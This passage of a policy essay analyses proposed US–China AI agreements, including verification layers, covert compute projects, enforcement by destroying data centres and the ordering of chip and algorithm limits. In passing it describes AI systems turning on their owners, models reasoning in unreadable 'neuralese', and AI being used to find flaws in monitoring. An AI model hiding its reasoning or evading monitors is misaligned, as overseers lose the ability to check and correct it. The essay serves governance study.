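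Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such a promise and who would keep it, since people have already rushed past many supposed red lines. The triggers could also be reached too late. By the time a quarter of workers had lost their jobs to AI, companies might have automated most AI research, and the economy might depend on the systems the slowdown was meant to restrain.

Both camps can support research on verification, which Friedman also calls a sensible investment. If monitoring equipment already existed when a crisis came, governments could choose measures they would otherwise be unable to check.

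### Plans that need many things to go right

AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A was that "too many low probability things" had to go right. Suppose the plan can work only if Washington proposes a deal, Beijing accepts it, the countries that make chips cooperate, and the next American president keeps the agreement. If each of these has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance that all four happen is about 6%.

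But these conditions are probably linked. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a crisis that frightens everyone. If it happens, each condition has a 90% chance of being met, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each is still 50% likely overall, but the chance that all four are met is now about 33%, because the same event makes all of them likely. These numbers are also invented, and a crisis wouldn't help much with technical conditions, such as whether the monitoring equipment works.

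Hobbhahn came to think that the plan's long list of conditions reflected how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz adds that any good plan to change the world depends on some unlikely events, but shouldn't depend on too many specific ones. The easier plans also depend on unlikely events. A race requires no agreement between governments, but it would end well only if a few companies learned to control superintelligence in about a year.

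*AI 2040* accepts that well-meaning but inexpert regulators would be less likely to botch Plan S, the long shutdown, than Plan A. Plan S is simpler because officials would mostly have to keep development stopped, whereas under Plan A they would have to judge one new system after another. In exchange for that simplicity, governments would have to give up much more at the start.

Greenblatt says that Plan A could also work if it were carried out only partially or carelessly. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, he argues that verification and very strong transparency alone would go a long way, and that governments could improve a poor version later. That is a good answer if governments adopt both measures. If companies published their algorithms before inspectors could find most of the chips, a covert project would get the research without having to do it.

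## What happens when someone refuses, cheats or withdraws

Enough political will may get an agreement signed, but the agreement also has to work when some governments stay out, leave or cheat in secret. Diplomats have long dealt with refusal and withdrawal, mostly in treaties on pollution and nuclear weapons. Secret AI projects have no close precedent, so the evidence about them comes from engineering studies, models and argument.

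### Bringing in the countries that refuse

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production of CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A country that stayed outside could have kept making them and taken the members' customers, so the drafters restricted trade with non-members. From 1990, members could not import the chemicals from non-members, and a later amendment banned exports to them from 1993. Members also stopped buying some goods that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A non-member could keep trading if it supplied data showing that it met the limits.

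China and India refused to join at first, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage. In 1990 the members also agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra costs of developing countries, which already had ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified. Nobody knows how many countries would have joined for the money alone or because of the trade rules alone.

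The exemption for countries that comply without joining would also be useful in an AI treaty. An American president who couldn't persuade two-thirds of the Senate to ratify the treaty might still accept its inspections and keep trading with its members. Scher and colleagues suggest much the same arrangement for Taiwan.

The comparison between the Montreal Protocol and an AI agreement is weaker on what a refuser would have to give up. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, so most countries lost little by joining. Members also lost little by cutting off non-members, which made the threat to do so easy to believe.

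In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus studied how large a trade penalty has to be to hold a group of countries together. In his model, club members adopt a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, only groups that cut emissions very little were stable. A tariff of a few per cent was enough to hold a large group together at a modest carbon price. At high carbon prices, small tariffs were much less effective, because joining cost more than staying out.

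Suppose that joining an agreement to limit AI training would cost a country with no leading developers 0.1% of its national income, while the members' trade penalties for staying out would cost it 0.5%. That country would have a good reason to join. But if a country's leaders expected superintelligence to make their country dominant, they would weigh the same 0.5% against everything they hoped to gain, and stay out. Trade penalties could therefore stop developers from moving to small countries with no rules, but penalties alone probably couldn't bring in the United States or China.

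A country that refuses may also outlast the penalties. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. The main suppliers of nuclear technology refused for years to sell to India on normal terms, but in 2008 they made an exception for it under US pressure. A large country that refused an AI agreement might expect a similar exception and wait for it.

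Several of the plans keep force in reserve for those who refuse. In the nuclear case, governments have mostly used force against weaker members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Nobody bombed India or Pakistan to stop their programmes. So a threat of force is most believable against a country that probably couldn't build superintelligence anyway.

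### What a country keeps when it leaves

A member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. It had run a reactor and learned to separate plutonium while it was a member, and the treaty didn't require it to give anything back. In 2009 the UN Security Council affirmed that a country stays responsible for violations it committed before leaving. That gives other countries grounds for a legal complaint but doesn't remove the plutonium. To address this gap, MIRI's draft would require a departing country to hand over or disable its large clusters during its year of notice.

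Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, ended almost six years before the treaty's limits did. The two countries stopped inspecting each other's bases in March 2020 because of Covid and never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 but said it would respect the limits on warheads until the treaty expired in 2026.

Each country could still watch the other's missile silos by satellite during those years. An AI agreement without inspections would leave countries with much less evidence, because satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are computing. Drafters could treat any long break in inspections as a violation in itself, whatever the reason given.

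The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran failed in yet another way. The negotiators had worried most about Iranian cheating, but the strongest party, the United States, left first. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, while inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran complied for about another year and then broke one limit after another. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, not far from weapons grade. President Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate, so his successor could withdraw on his own. If an American president joined an AI agreement in the same way, China would have to plan for the possibility that the next president would leave it.

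An AI agreement could copy one feature of the Iran deal, its rule for restoring sanctions. A permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto sanctions. Under the deal, if one participant complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month.

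In MIRI's two-member council, each superpower could probably block a formal finding against itself. It would lose this protection if modest penalties began automatically after a complaint and stopped only when both members agreed. But either country could then punish the other by making a false complaint, so the first penalties would have to be easy to reverse.

A country that leaves an AI agreement keeps what its engineers have learned. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said that if Plan A collapsed, the world should return to roughly where it stood before the deal, without the data centres built since. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's essay on the plan, points out that China would still have caught up on algorithms, which companies would have been publishing for years, and most likely on chip technology too. If nobody destroyed the new data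 centres, China would also keep far more compute than it has now. A country that joined to catch up would be most tempted to leave once it had caught up.

### Six layers of checks on secret violations

Secret violations have to be detected, unlike open refusals and withdrawals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, describes how to detect them. It draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

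Inspectors would have to check declared work and look for undeclared work. For declared work, they would confirm that a developer trained and used its models as it claimed, and that the models passed any tests the rules required. They would also account for all the computing done in known data centres and make sure that nobody was running a hidden one. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks:

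| Layer | How it would work | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record what they run, and inspectors check the records confidentially | Engineers need secure designs that both sides trust, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers have to develop suitable taps and a way to confirm that a cluster did nothing else |
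| Sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and inspectors rerun samples of the declared work | Inspectors need tamper-proof equipment and good estimates of how much power a given job should use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
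| National intelligence | Each government gathers its own evidence | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The taps and sensors are the most practical choice for existing data centres because they could be added to the chips already there. They would need small computing clusters that both countries could guard, where inspectors could analyse the data without exposing a company's secrets.

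Using several layers helps because each may catch what another misses. Suppose three layers each have a 60% chance of detecting a violation. If they fail independently, at least one will detect it about 94% of the time. But if all three always fail together, the chance is still 60%. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as largely independent, and whistleblowers and power meters do seem unlikely to fail for the same reason.

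Governments could fairly quickly start using the three layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could still be circumvented until engineers make substantial progress. An agreement signed now would therefore rely mostly on informants, interviews and spies.

Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, they would install single-purpose monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had verified, where they could run checks without revealing private data. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's estimate that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, which is small by the industry's standards, and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

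IFP, an American think tank, recommends that CAISI lead a consortium with companies to develop verification technology. The consortium would set up testbeds, run prize competitions and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. This work would be more useful than another design study because teams could try to defeat the equipment before two governments had to trust it.

Even good verification wouldn't make a bad rule effective. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors might prove that a developer stayed below a training limit without showing that its model was safe. They also warn that monitoring could expose company secrets or concentrate power, and want several parties to approve any penalty that governments impose through the monitoring equipment.

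### How far a covert project could get

The AI Futures Project has modelled a covert Chinese project that starts with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The group estimates a less than 10% chance that such a project would both stay hidden and move fast enough to succeed, and concludes that China would gain nothing by trying. A reader quoted this estimate in a discussion on the group's blog.

Most of the covert project's disadvantage comes from having less compute. A co-author of the scenario has said that it would have about one-thirtieth as much as the leading companies had before the deal. In the scenario, the project would need more than ten years to do what the companies would have done in about one without a deal, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion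 about five times as fast. By that rule, a project with one-thirtieth of the compute would take about 11 years to do a year's work.

How long a hidden project would take depends heavily on how many chips stay hidden. The 500,000 in the model are only 0.25% of the 200 million expected worldwide in early 2029. Astral Codex Ten reports that 1.5% are untraceable, although the essay applies that figure to all the world's chips in one place and to China's alone in another. If a government hid 1.5% of the world's chips, it would have 3 million. Its disadvantage would then be about five to one, and by the same rule a year's work would take only about three years.

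Past smuggling suggests how many chips officials can lose track of. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI compute and more than the covert project would have. But those smugglers only had to get past American export controls. A joint search could also check electricity use inside China, and many of the chips probably sit in commercial data centres large enough to find.

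Old chips would also wear out. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, one reader said that most AI chips seem to fail after about five years. If so, a project that lasted more than ten years would have to replace nearly all of its chips at least once, perhaps twice, while inspectors watched every factory.

The same reader doubted that either superpower would try to cheat, because two governments frightened enough to sign the deal would probably be too frightened to break it. The reader also thought spies had a better than 70% chance of finding a covert project in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. Someone replied that fear would make both governments agree to a lower limit, but each could still gain an advantage by going slightly above it. The reader answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating, which is true, but neither government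 is likely to rely on the other to do so.

The reader who quoted the 10% estimate had a different objection, that China might sign the deal mainly to slow the United States down while running a covert project, and so gain even if the project failed. This is a good reason to doubt China's motives for signing, but a weaker reason to expect cheating, because discovery of the project could end the deal that slows the United States down.

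The AI Futures Project is less confident in its figures than readers might assume. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the model as the team's best guess, reports that many team members had different intuitions, and says that more work is likely to improve the analysis significantly. The project's main reply to critics doesn't depend on exact numbers. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that the present situation already amounts to a group of covert projects inside the leading companies. A deal that left one small covert project would therefore still be better than no deal.

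### When cheating pays

A government deciding whether to cheat would compare what it could win with what it could lose. Let *G* be its gain if it cheats successfully and *L* its loss if others punish it. Let *d* be the probability that they detect the cheating, and *e* the probability that they then carry out the punishment. The chance of punishment is *d* × *e*. If punishment also takes away the gain, cheating is worth *G* × (1 − *de*) − *L* × *de* on average. This is positive, and cheating pays, whenever

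*d* × *e* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose *G* and *L* are equal, so the right-hand side is one half. Suppose also that inspectors detect 90% of violations, but governments carry out the punishment only half the time. The chance of punishment is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below one half, so a cheater can still expect to gain even though inspectors detect most violations.

Better inspections would hardly help in this example. If inspectors caught every violation, the overall chance of punishment would rise only to 50%, and the government's expected gain from cheating would equal its expected loss. If instead the chance of punishing a detected violation rose from 50% to 60%, the overall chance would be 54%, and the government would expect to lose by cheating.

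Whether a government cheats also depends on how much it expects to gain. If it thought it would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from punishment, it would cheat unless the chance of punishment was above 90%. Leaders who expected superintelligence to give them lasting control over their rivals might therefore cheat even if their chance of success was below 10%, especially if some failed projects went unpunished.

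Fear of AI lowers *G*. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a country's nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to turn on their owner, whereas AI systems probably would under current conditions. Leaders who agreed with him would see little to gain from a rushed secret project. Evidence of AI's dangers can therefore strengthen an agreement even if inspections don't change, but leaders who play down those dangers would be harder to deter.

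### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Davidson sees three challenges for MACD, Plan A's main punishment, and each weakens a different part of the calculation.

The first is to detect a violation quickly and reliably. Davidson estimates that the chips added under the plan could shorten a year-long intelligence explosion to about two weeks by 2033 and less than a day by 2040. If inspectors needed several days, they might notice too late. Cheats could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that developers everywhere train their models to refuse to help with this, but admits this is tricky because engineers have to look for the same flaws to fix them.

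Governments would then have to destroy the compute quickly, because a cheat could use any delay to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres and the countries that host them. A cheat could also use the delay to save its model and methods. The calculation above assumed that a punished cheat keeps nothing. If it kept half of what it had hoped to gain, and *G* equalled *L*, the chance of punishment would have to exceed two-thirds, rather than one half, to deter it.

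Enforcement becomes harder once a third power catches up. If Europe reached the frontier, some of its data centres might be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones within China's reach. China and Europe could also cheat together, and the United States alone couldn't stop them.

Davidson worries most that a country that has been cheated might not carry out its threat. Suppose the United States breaks the agreement and China finds out. China could carry out the threat, in which case both countries would lose almost all their data centres, or it could join the race and both would keep them. It might prefer to race, because the economic damage from carrying out the threat would be certain and immediate, while the danger from racing would be a matter of opinion.

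Destroying the data centres wouldn't restore a fair contest either. Under Plan A, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. But each country would also keep a protected reserve at about its level before the deal, and the American reserve would be ten times as large as China's. China would therefore fall further behind if it punished an American violation, while the United States would improve its relative position by punishing a Chinese one. This probably makes the threat more believable when it comes from the United States.

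Davidson argues that the victim would have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots as well as its computing, or the cheat could soon rebuild. By then, those factories and robots might make up most of the economy. He points to Nvidia's lobbying against export controls as a small early example of the resistance any leader would face.

Fear of retaliation could prevent the punishment on which Plan A relies. Under MACD, a victim has to strike even though it expects to lose its own data centres in return. Mutual assured destruction therefore offers little reassurance, because in the nuclear case the same fear stops each country from striking.

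The victim would be more willing to strike if its leaders believed that a fast race would probably end in everyone losing control of AI, because racing would then be worse than losing every data centre. Davidson accepts this, but he doubts that the belief would survive several changes of leader. The messages that keep the chips running might also help if officials had to renew them every day, because a hesitant government would then shut down its rival's chips by doing nothing. With automatic renewal, the chips would stay on until the government acted.

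Davidson suggests taking the decision away from people by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation. This would make punishment much more certain but false alarms far more dangerous. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be nearly 10%. Automatic bombing would also conflict with Baker and colleagues' advice that several parties should approve any enforcement, because getting that approval takes time that MACD might not allow.

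Davidson has doubts about Plan A but is sympathetic to it, and thinks it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination. The AI Futures Project's *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that a world war after a failed deal would be no worse than one caused by AI without a deal. That is probably too optimistic if Davidson is right about how fast AI would advance after a deal collapsed.

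### No missile on the radar

A nuclear attack gives a clear signal because radar stations can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows that the other has such stations. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks how well nuclear deterrence would work if each country relied instead on a panel of experts who often disagreed about whether anyone had launched. It argues that governments watching for an intelligence explosion would be in much the same position.

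An unclear signal would make it harder to punish real violations and easier to invent false ones. The critic imagines China deciding that it needs AI chips less than the United States does and triggering MACD to gain an advantage. An unstable American president might also trigger it on a whim. Leaders in both countries would consider such cases before signing.

Drafters could choose a clearer trigger by picking something inspectors can see. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could count a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Everyone can tell when a government has locked inspectors out, while experts may argue for weeks about whether a model is improving itself. This rule wouldn't catch a cheat who kept cooperating and fooled the inspectors.

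Kokotajlo expects Plan A to work more like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War than like a treaty that officials sign and file away. He told Rodriguez and Cox that hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, even though neither government fully trusted the other. This contact could clear up many misunderstandings before anyone considered force, but it would help less if one side was deliberately misleading the other.

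Detection might improve with time. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, observes that AI will help little with enforcement when the deal begins but much more later. In the scenario, reliable lie detectors eventually let officials prove that they aren't cheating, and anyone who refuses the test has to explain why. If lie detectors worked, they would help catch cheating that chip monitoring misses. But nobody can count on them yet, and governments would have to enforce the deal without them in the early years.

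### When knowing more makes a race worse

All these forms of verification assume that governments are safer when they know more about one another. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman questioned this in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much care to take, but more care slows it down. The first team to finish wins, but if it took too little care, its AI may cause a disaster that harms everyone.

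"Racing to the Precipice" finds that the danger rises with the number of teams and with how much they dislike the thought of a rival winning. It can also rise when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. If the teams are complete enemies and all know each other's abilities, the leader takes exactly as much care as its lead allows, which is a lot when it is far ahead and almost none when a rival is just behind. A leader that didn't know how close its rival was might not cut its precautions so far.

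This result doesn't directly apply to a verified agreement. The teams in the model can't make binding promises, inspect each other's precautions or punish carelessness. They learn only how close the race is. Under Plan A, governments would also learn how carefully each company was working, and could stop any that went too fast. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, that kind of knowledge lets both sides hold back.

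The warning applies more to the periods before limits take effect and after they fail. In the early stages of the path Scher and colleagues sketch, the United States and China would exchange reports on their most important AI systems while companies remained free to race. A report showing a rival close behind could push the leader to hurry. If Plan A broke down, each government would know that the other had almost the same algorithms and was close to it in the race. Many more companies would be at the frontier, which also raises the danger in the model.

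Inspectors could reduce this problem by confirming that a company had kept the rules without revealing how capable its systems were. Baker and colleagues describe confidential checks that would suit such an agreement. Plan A's open research removes the protection of not knowing how close a rival is, which is a good trade only while the limits hold.

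## How early steps limit later ones

A government can't take back what its rival has learned about it, so whichever side reveals information first takes a risk that the other avoids. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed abolishing the atomic bomb, but they couldn't agree on who should take that risk.

### Inspection first or disarmament first

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his country's plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs, and its inspectors would look for secret work. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had.

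Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic bombs and would destroy its existing ones within three months. Governments would work out the controls afterwards.

The United States had about nine bombs at the time and the Soviet Union had none. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to show foreigners its mines and factories while only the United States had bombs. If the deal had then collapsed, the United States would have known which sites to bomb. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were building some. Each government had chosen the order that would leave the other worse off if the deal failed halfway.

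At the end of the year, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The first Soviet test followed in August 1949. A better order of steps might not have changed the outcome, because Stalin wanted a bomb and already had a project under way.

Negotiators can reduce the problem by dividing a deal into small steps that both sides take at the same time. In Plan A, for example, the United States and China begin by declaring their chips and pausing training together. The next step is harder to divide, because the two governments must choose whether to let chips or algorithms improve first.

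### The dry-tinder calculation

Plan A lets companies add chips quickly but holds back better algorithms. In his essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson compares this to people who stop a fire outside their city and then build huge structures out of dry tinder to study it. If they lose control of the fire, it will burn through the city much faster than it would have before.

Davidson quantifies this using the AI Futures Project's own estimates. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and much more slowly after that. He rounds this to a hundredfold rise by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold rise by 2040. By the project's rule, each tenfold rise makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The first hundredfold rise therefore makes it about 25 times as fast (5²), and the full ten-thousandfold rise by 2040 makes it roughly 600 times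 as fast (5⁴ = 625).

| When the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for a process that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | the same | the same | one year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | about 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | about 14 hours |

The danger would also grow as forbidden methods accumulated in published research, because anyone who broke the deal could immediately use them all. Each year, more companies and countries would become able to set off a fast intelligence explosion, so each would have more rivals to fear and more reason to move first.

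The result depends mostly on the assumption that ten times the compute gives five times the speed. If ten times the compute gave only three times the speed, a year's progress in 2040 would take four or five days, and if it gave twice the speed, about three weeks. The chip forecast matters less. At the slow end of the scenario's range for the late 2030s, a year's progress would still take only about a day and a half.

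The calculation also assumes that more chips speed up every part of the work. Some parts may involve waits that chips can't shorten, such as a week for an experiment's result. If such waits made up 5% of the original year, the explosion would take about 19 days in 2040, because the waits alone would last 18 days. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the figure of 600 is very uncertain. But even three weeks would give governments little time to discover a violation and agree on a response.

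How much harm the extra speed does depends on how dangerous an explosion would have been anyway. Davidson points out that if an explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make things worse. If the risk was 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could make things much worse. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless therefore have less reason to worry about the extra chips than people who think it will probably go well.

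All this applies only if the new chips outlast the deal. Plan A calls for destroying them if the deal breaks down, but Davidson doubts that governments would do this. This matters because the scenario's own team gives the deal only about an even chance of lasting intact until 2040.

### Holding back chips first

Davidson leans towards the opposite order. Governments would ban new chips and chip factories at first and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the ban turned out to be a mistake, they could lift it, though the new chips would take a while to arrive. If they let the number of chips grow first and then found they couldn't detect violations quickly enough, they would have to demolish data centres and factories that much of the economy relied on.

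This is an argument from option value, the value of being able to change course after learning more. Suppose the right order is worth 10 points and governments will learn which order is right only after they have started. A government that wrongly starts with algorithms loses 2 points by switching to chips, which leaves it with 8. A government that wrongly starts with chips loses 8 points by switching to algorithms, which leaves it with 2. With these invented numbers, a government should start with chips only if it is more than 80% sure that starting with chips is right.

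Davidson expects governments to learn a lot that would help them choose. They would find out whether they could destroy a cheat's data centres in time, whether inspectors could get rid of covert projects entirely, and whether developers could design software that was of little use to anyone with only a few chips.

Davidson admits that his order has a serious drawback. Companies with plenty of chips can run enormous models that reason in words people can read, but having few chips would give them more reason to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers no human can follow. He replies that people will have to learn to align such systems eventually, and could get help from weaker AI that still reasons in words. He says he isn't sure which order is safer, and suspects the AI Futures Project isn't either.

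### Why the AI Futures Project would add chips first

The project's main reason is that algorithms leak. A researcher can memorise many of the best ideas and take them home. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under different rules. With fully open research, about 67% would leak. If researchers worked at guarded sites that they could leave, and released only edited reports, about 47% would. If they had to stay at those sites and could send nothing out, about 14% still would. The supplement's main proposal is to prevent companies from developing new algorithms.

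If leaks can't be stopped, Davidson's order isn't easy to reverse either. In the example with points, suppose a government that wrongly started with algorithms also lost 8 points by switching, because covert projects already had the new methods. Starting with algorithms would then lose its advantage, and the government should choose whichever order it thought more likely to be right. The two sides therefore worry about different kinds of permanence, since a government can destroy chips but may not dare to, and no one can make an algorithm secret again once it has leaked.

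The supplement gives neuralese as an example of how openness would discourage new algorithms. A company might develop neuralese today for fear that a competitor will do so first. If everyone had to publish their research, the company would see that nobody else was working on neuralese, and its competitors would immediately share any advantage it gained.

The choice between holding back algorithms or chips first therefore also determines how open research can be. Starting with algorithms calls for secrecy, which would make it harder for outsiders to check companies' safety claims. Starting with chips allows much more openness, because there are fewer new ideas to steal. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* favours openness on the grounds that bad regulation is a bigger danger than covert projects. A government that trusted its regulators but feared hidden data centres could reasonably choose the opposite.

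A reader of Forethought also objected that progress from better algorithms would be harder to predict, because someone might invent an AI that needed far fewer examples and kept learning as it worked.

### How much algorithms depend on chips

The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers knew how much a good algorithm helps someone with few chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. In training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer was about six times as compute-efficient as the LSTM. At 10¹⁷ operations it was 28 times as efficient, and extrapolating to the scale of the original 2017 transformer gives about 91 times.

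If most new algorithms behave like this, both orders look safer. A stolen algorithm would help a small covert project much less than it would help the legal data centres, which supports Davidson's case. A cap on chips would also slow progress in algorithms, because many ideas would no longer yield gains. But the transformer is only one design, and a single breakthrough that worked well on small computers could do a great deal of harm.

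A cap on chips might not prevent an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI systems can do all AI research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating without new hardware. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. A cap would make an explosion slower and perhaps less likely, but governments would still have to limit automated research.

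"Plan A*" would restrict chips throughout the slowdown, whereas Davidson would restrict them at first and leave open adding more later. "Plan A*" therefore gives up the advantages of large, readable models for much longer.

Another participant in the discussion of the scenario wanted a long shutdown to include a ban on research into more efficient chips, as well as cuts in the number of chips and factories. Otherwise, decades of improvements in chips could make the eventual restart much faster. Restarting with less compute than the world has now would limit the speed of any race without anyone having to bomb a data centre to enforce the limit.

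Governments don't have to decide on the first day of a deal whether to loosen limits on chips or algorithms first. Plan A already starts with a pause on new training, and governments could hold back both during that pause while they test monitoring equipment and measure how well new methods work at small scale. Each extra month would cost companies money and delay useful products, but governments would still be able to choose either order.

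### What China would keep if a deal failed

Even if Plan A later collapsed, it would change the balance between the United States and China. The table shows each side's share of the world's AI compute, based on the scenario's figures as Davidson reports them.

| Situation | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| In 2040, if the new data centres survive | 35% | 20% | 45% |
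| In 2040, if only protected reserves survive | 80% | 8% | 12% |

If the new data centres survived, the American advantage in compute would fall from tenfold to less than twofold. Whether or not the data centres survived, China would keep the published algorithms, and Davidson thinks its strength in manufacturing could plausibly make it dominant. He fears that this would end in a single global dictatorship, and would like to see versions of the plan that changed the balance less.

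*AI 2040 Transparency Plan* counts it as a benefit that companies in several countries would keep up with the leaders, because this makes it harder for any one group to take control. That reassures people who worry most about a few American executives or officials, but people who worry most about Beijing could see it as a drawback.

Negotiators would face a new form of the 1946 problem. The United States couldn't take back its algorithms once it had published them, so American negotiators would want that step to come late. China would want it early, because access to American research is one of its main reasons to sign. One compromise would be to start with guarded sites and edited reports, and publish more as each side kept its promises. The governments could move from partial to full openness later, but they couldn't reverse full openness. However, the public would see the least in the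 early years, when officials were deciding the rules.

### The cost of starting verification late

If engineers start work on the monitoring equipment only after governments sign a deal, either the pause has to last one to two years longer, by Astral Codex Ten's estimate, or each side has to rely on the other's word. More money at that point might not help much, because teams need time to attack each design, find its weaknesses and try again.

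Delay also makes the eventual search for hidden chips harder. If AI chips last about five years, those made in 2027 without security features will still be running in 2032. If inspectors always miss 1.5% of the world's chips and the total doubles every year, starting two years later would leave four times as many hidden.

Unlike most early steps, work on verification rules out few later options. A government that pays for it can still race, negotiate or do nothing. The main risk is that officials come to treat the research as a substitute for deciding on limits.

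### Powers that outlast the emergency

Governments find monitoring powers hard to give up once they have them. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 to help organise the war effort and ration food. Police were still demanding them years after the war. The government abolished them only in 1952, after a motorist had refused to show his and the judges who heard his appeal had criticised the practice. In 2001 the US Congress gave investigators wider powers to obtain business records and set them to expire at the end of 2005, but it renewed them repeatedly and they did not lapse until 2020.

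AI agreements could last much longer than either emergency, since several of the plans allow for decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concedes that governments could abuse the power to shut down AI for authoritarian ends. It says careful design and shared enforcement can reduce this risk, but it still rates the danger of bad lock-in, where harmful values or a harmful regime become permanent, as medium under a halt.

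The scope of monitoring matters as much as its duration. Counting chips in large data centres reveals little about ordinary people, but records of what they ask an AI system can reveal their illnesses, politics and business plans. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would require data centres to keep records when people use AI for dangerous work, such as building chipmaking equipment or doing research related to engineered pandemics. Most everyday users could choose a service that keeps no records, but only with models somewhat behind the frontier.

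This would protect most people at first, but it would still require a system for collecting records of dangerous work. A later government could extend that system to journalists or political opponents just by changing the definition of "dangerous". Expiry dates give some protection, though the American example suggests they work only if legislators are willing to let measures lapse. In MIRI's draft, emergency changes to the limits expire after thirty days unless both governments approve them.

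The order in which governments hold back chips and algorithms also affects privacy. If algorithms keep improving, inspectors have to look at smaller and smaller computers. This is another reason to hold back algorithms, although restricting research would mean watching scientists instead.

### When one strategy can lead to another

Some planners accept a strategy they dislike because they hope it will lead to a better one. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describes four scenarios and asks how the world might move between them. It rates their risks as follows:

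| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The agenda favours the first scenario, so its ratings are no surprise. Its discussion of moving between scenarios is useful even to readers who disagree with the ratings.

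Light-Touch, in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone, could end without disaster in three ways. One country might use its lead to impose controls on everyone else. Defensive technology might become good enough to protect people from harmful AI. Or governments might reach a verifiable agreement. This scenario leaves room for diplomacy, because a private industry alarms China less than a military programme would. But an agreement becomes harder to reach with each theft or release of a powerful model.

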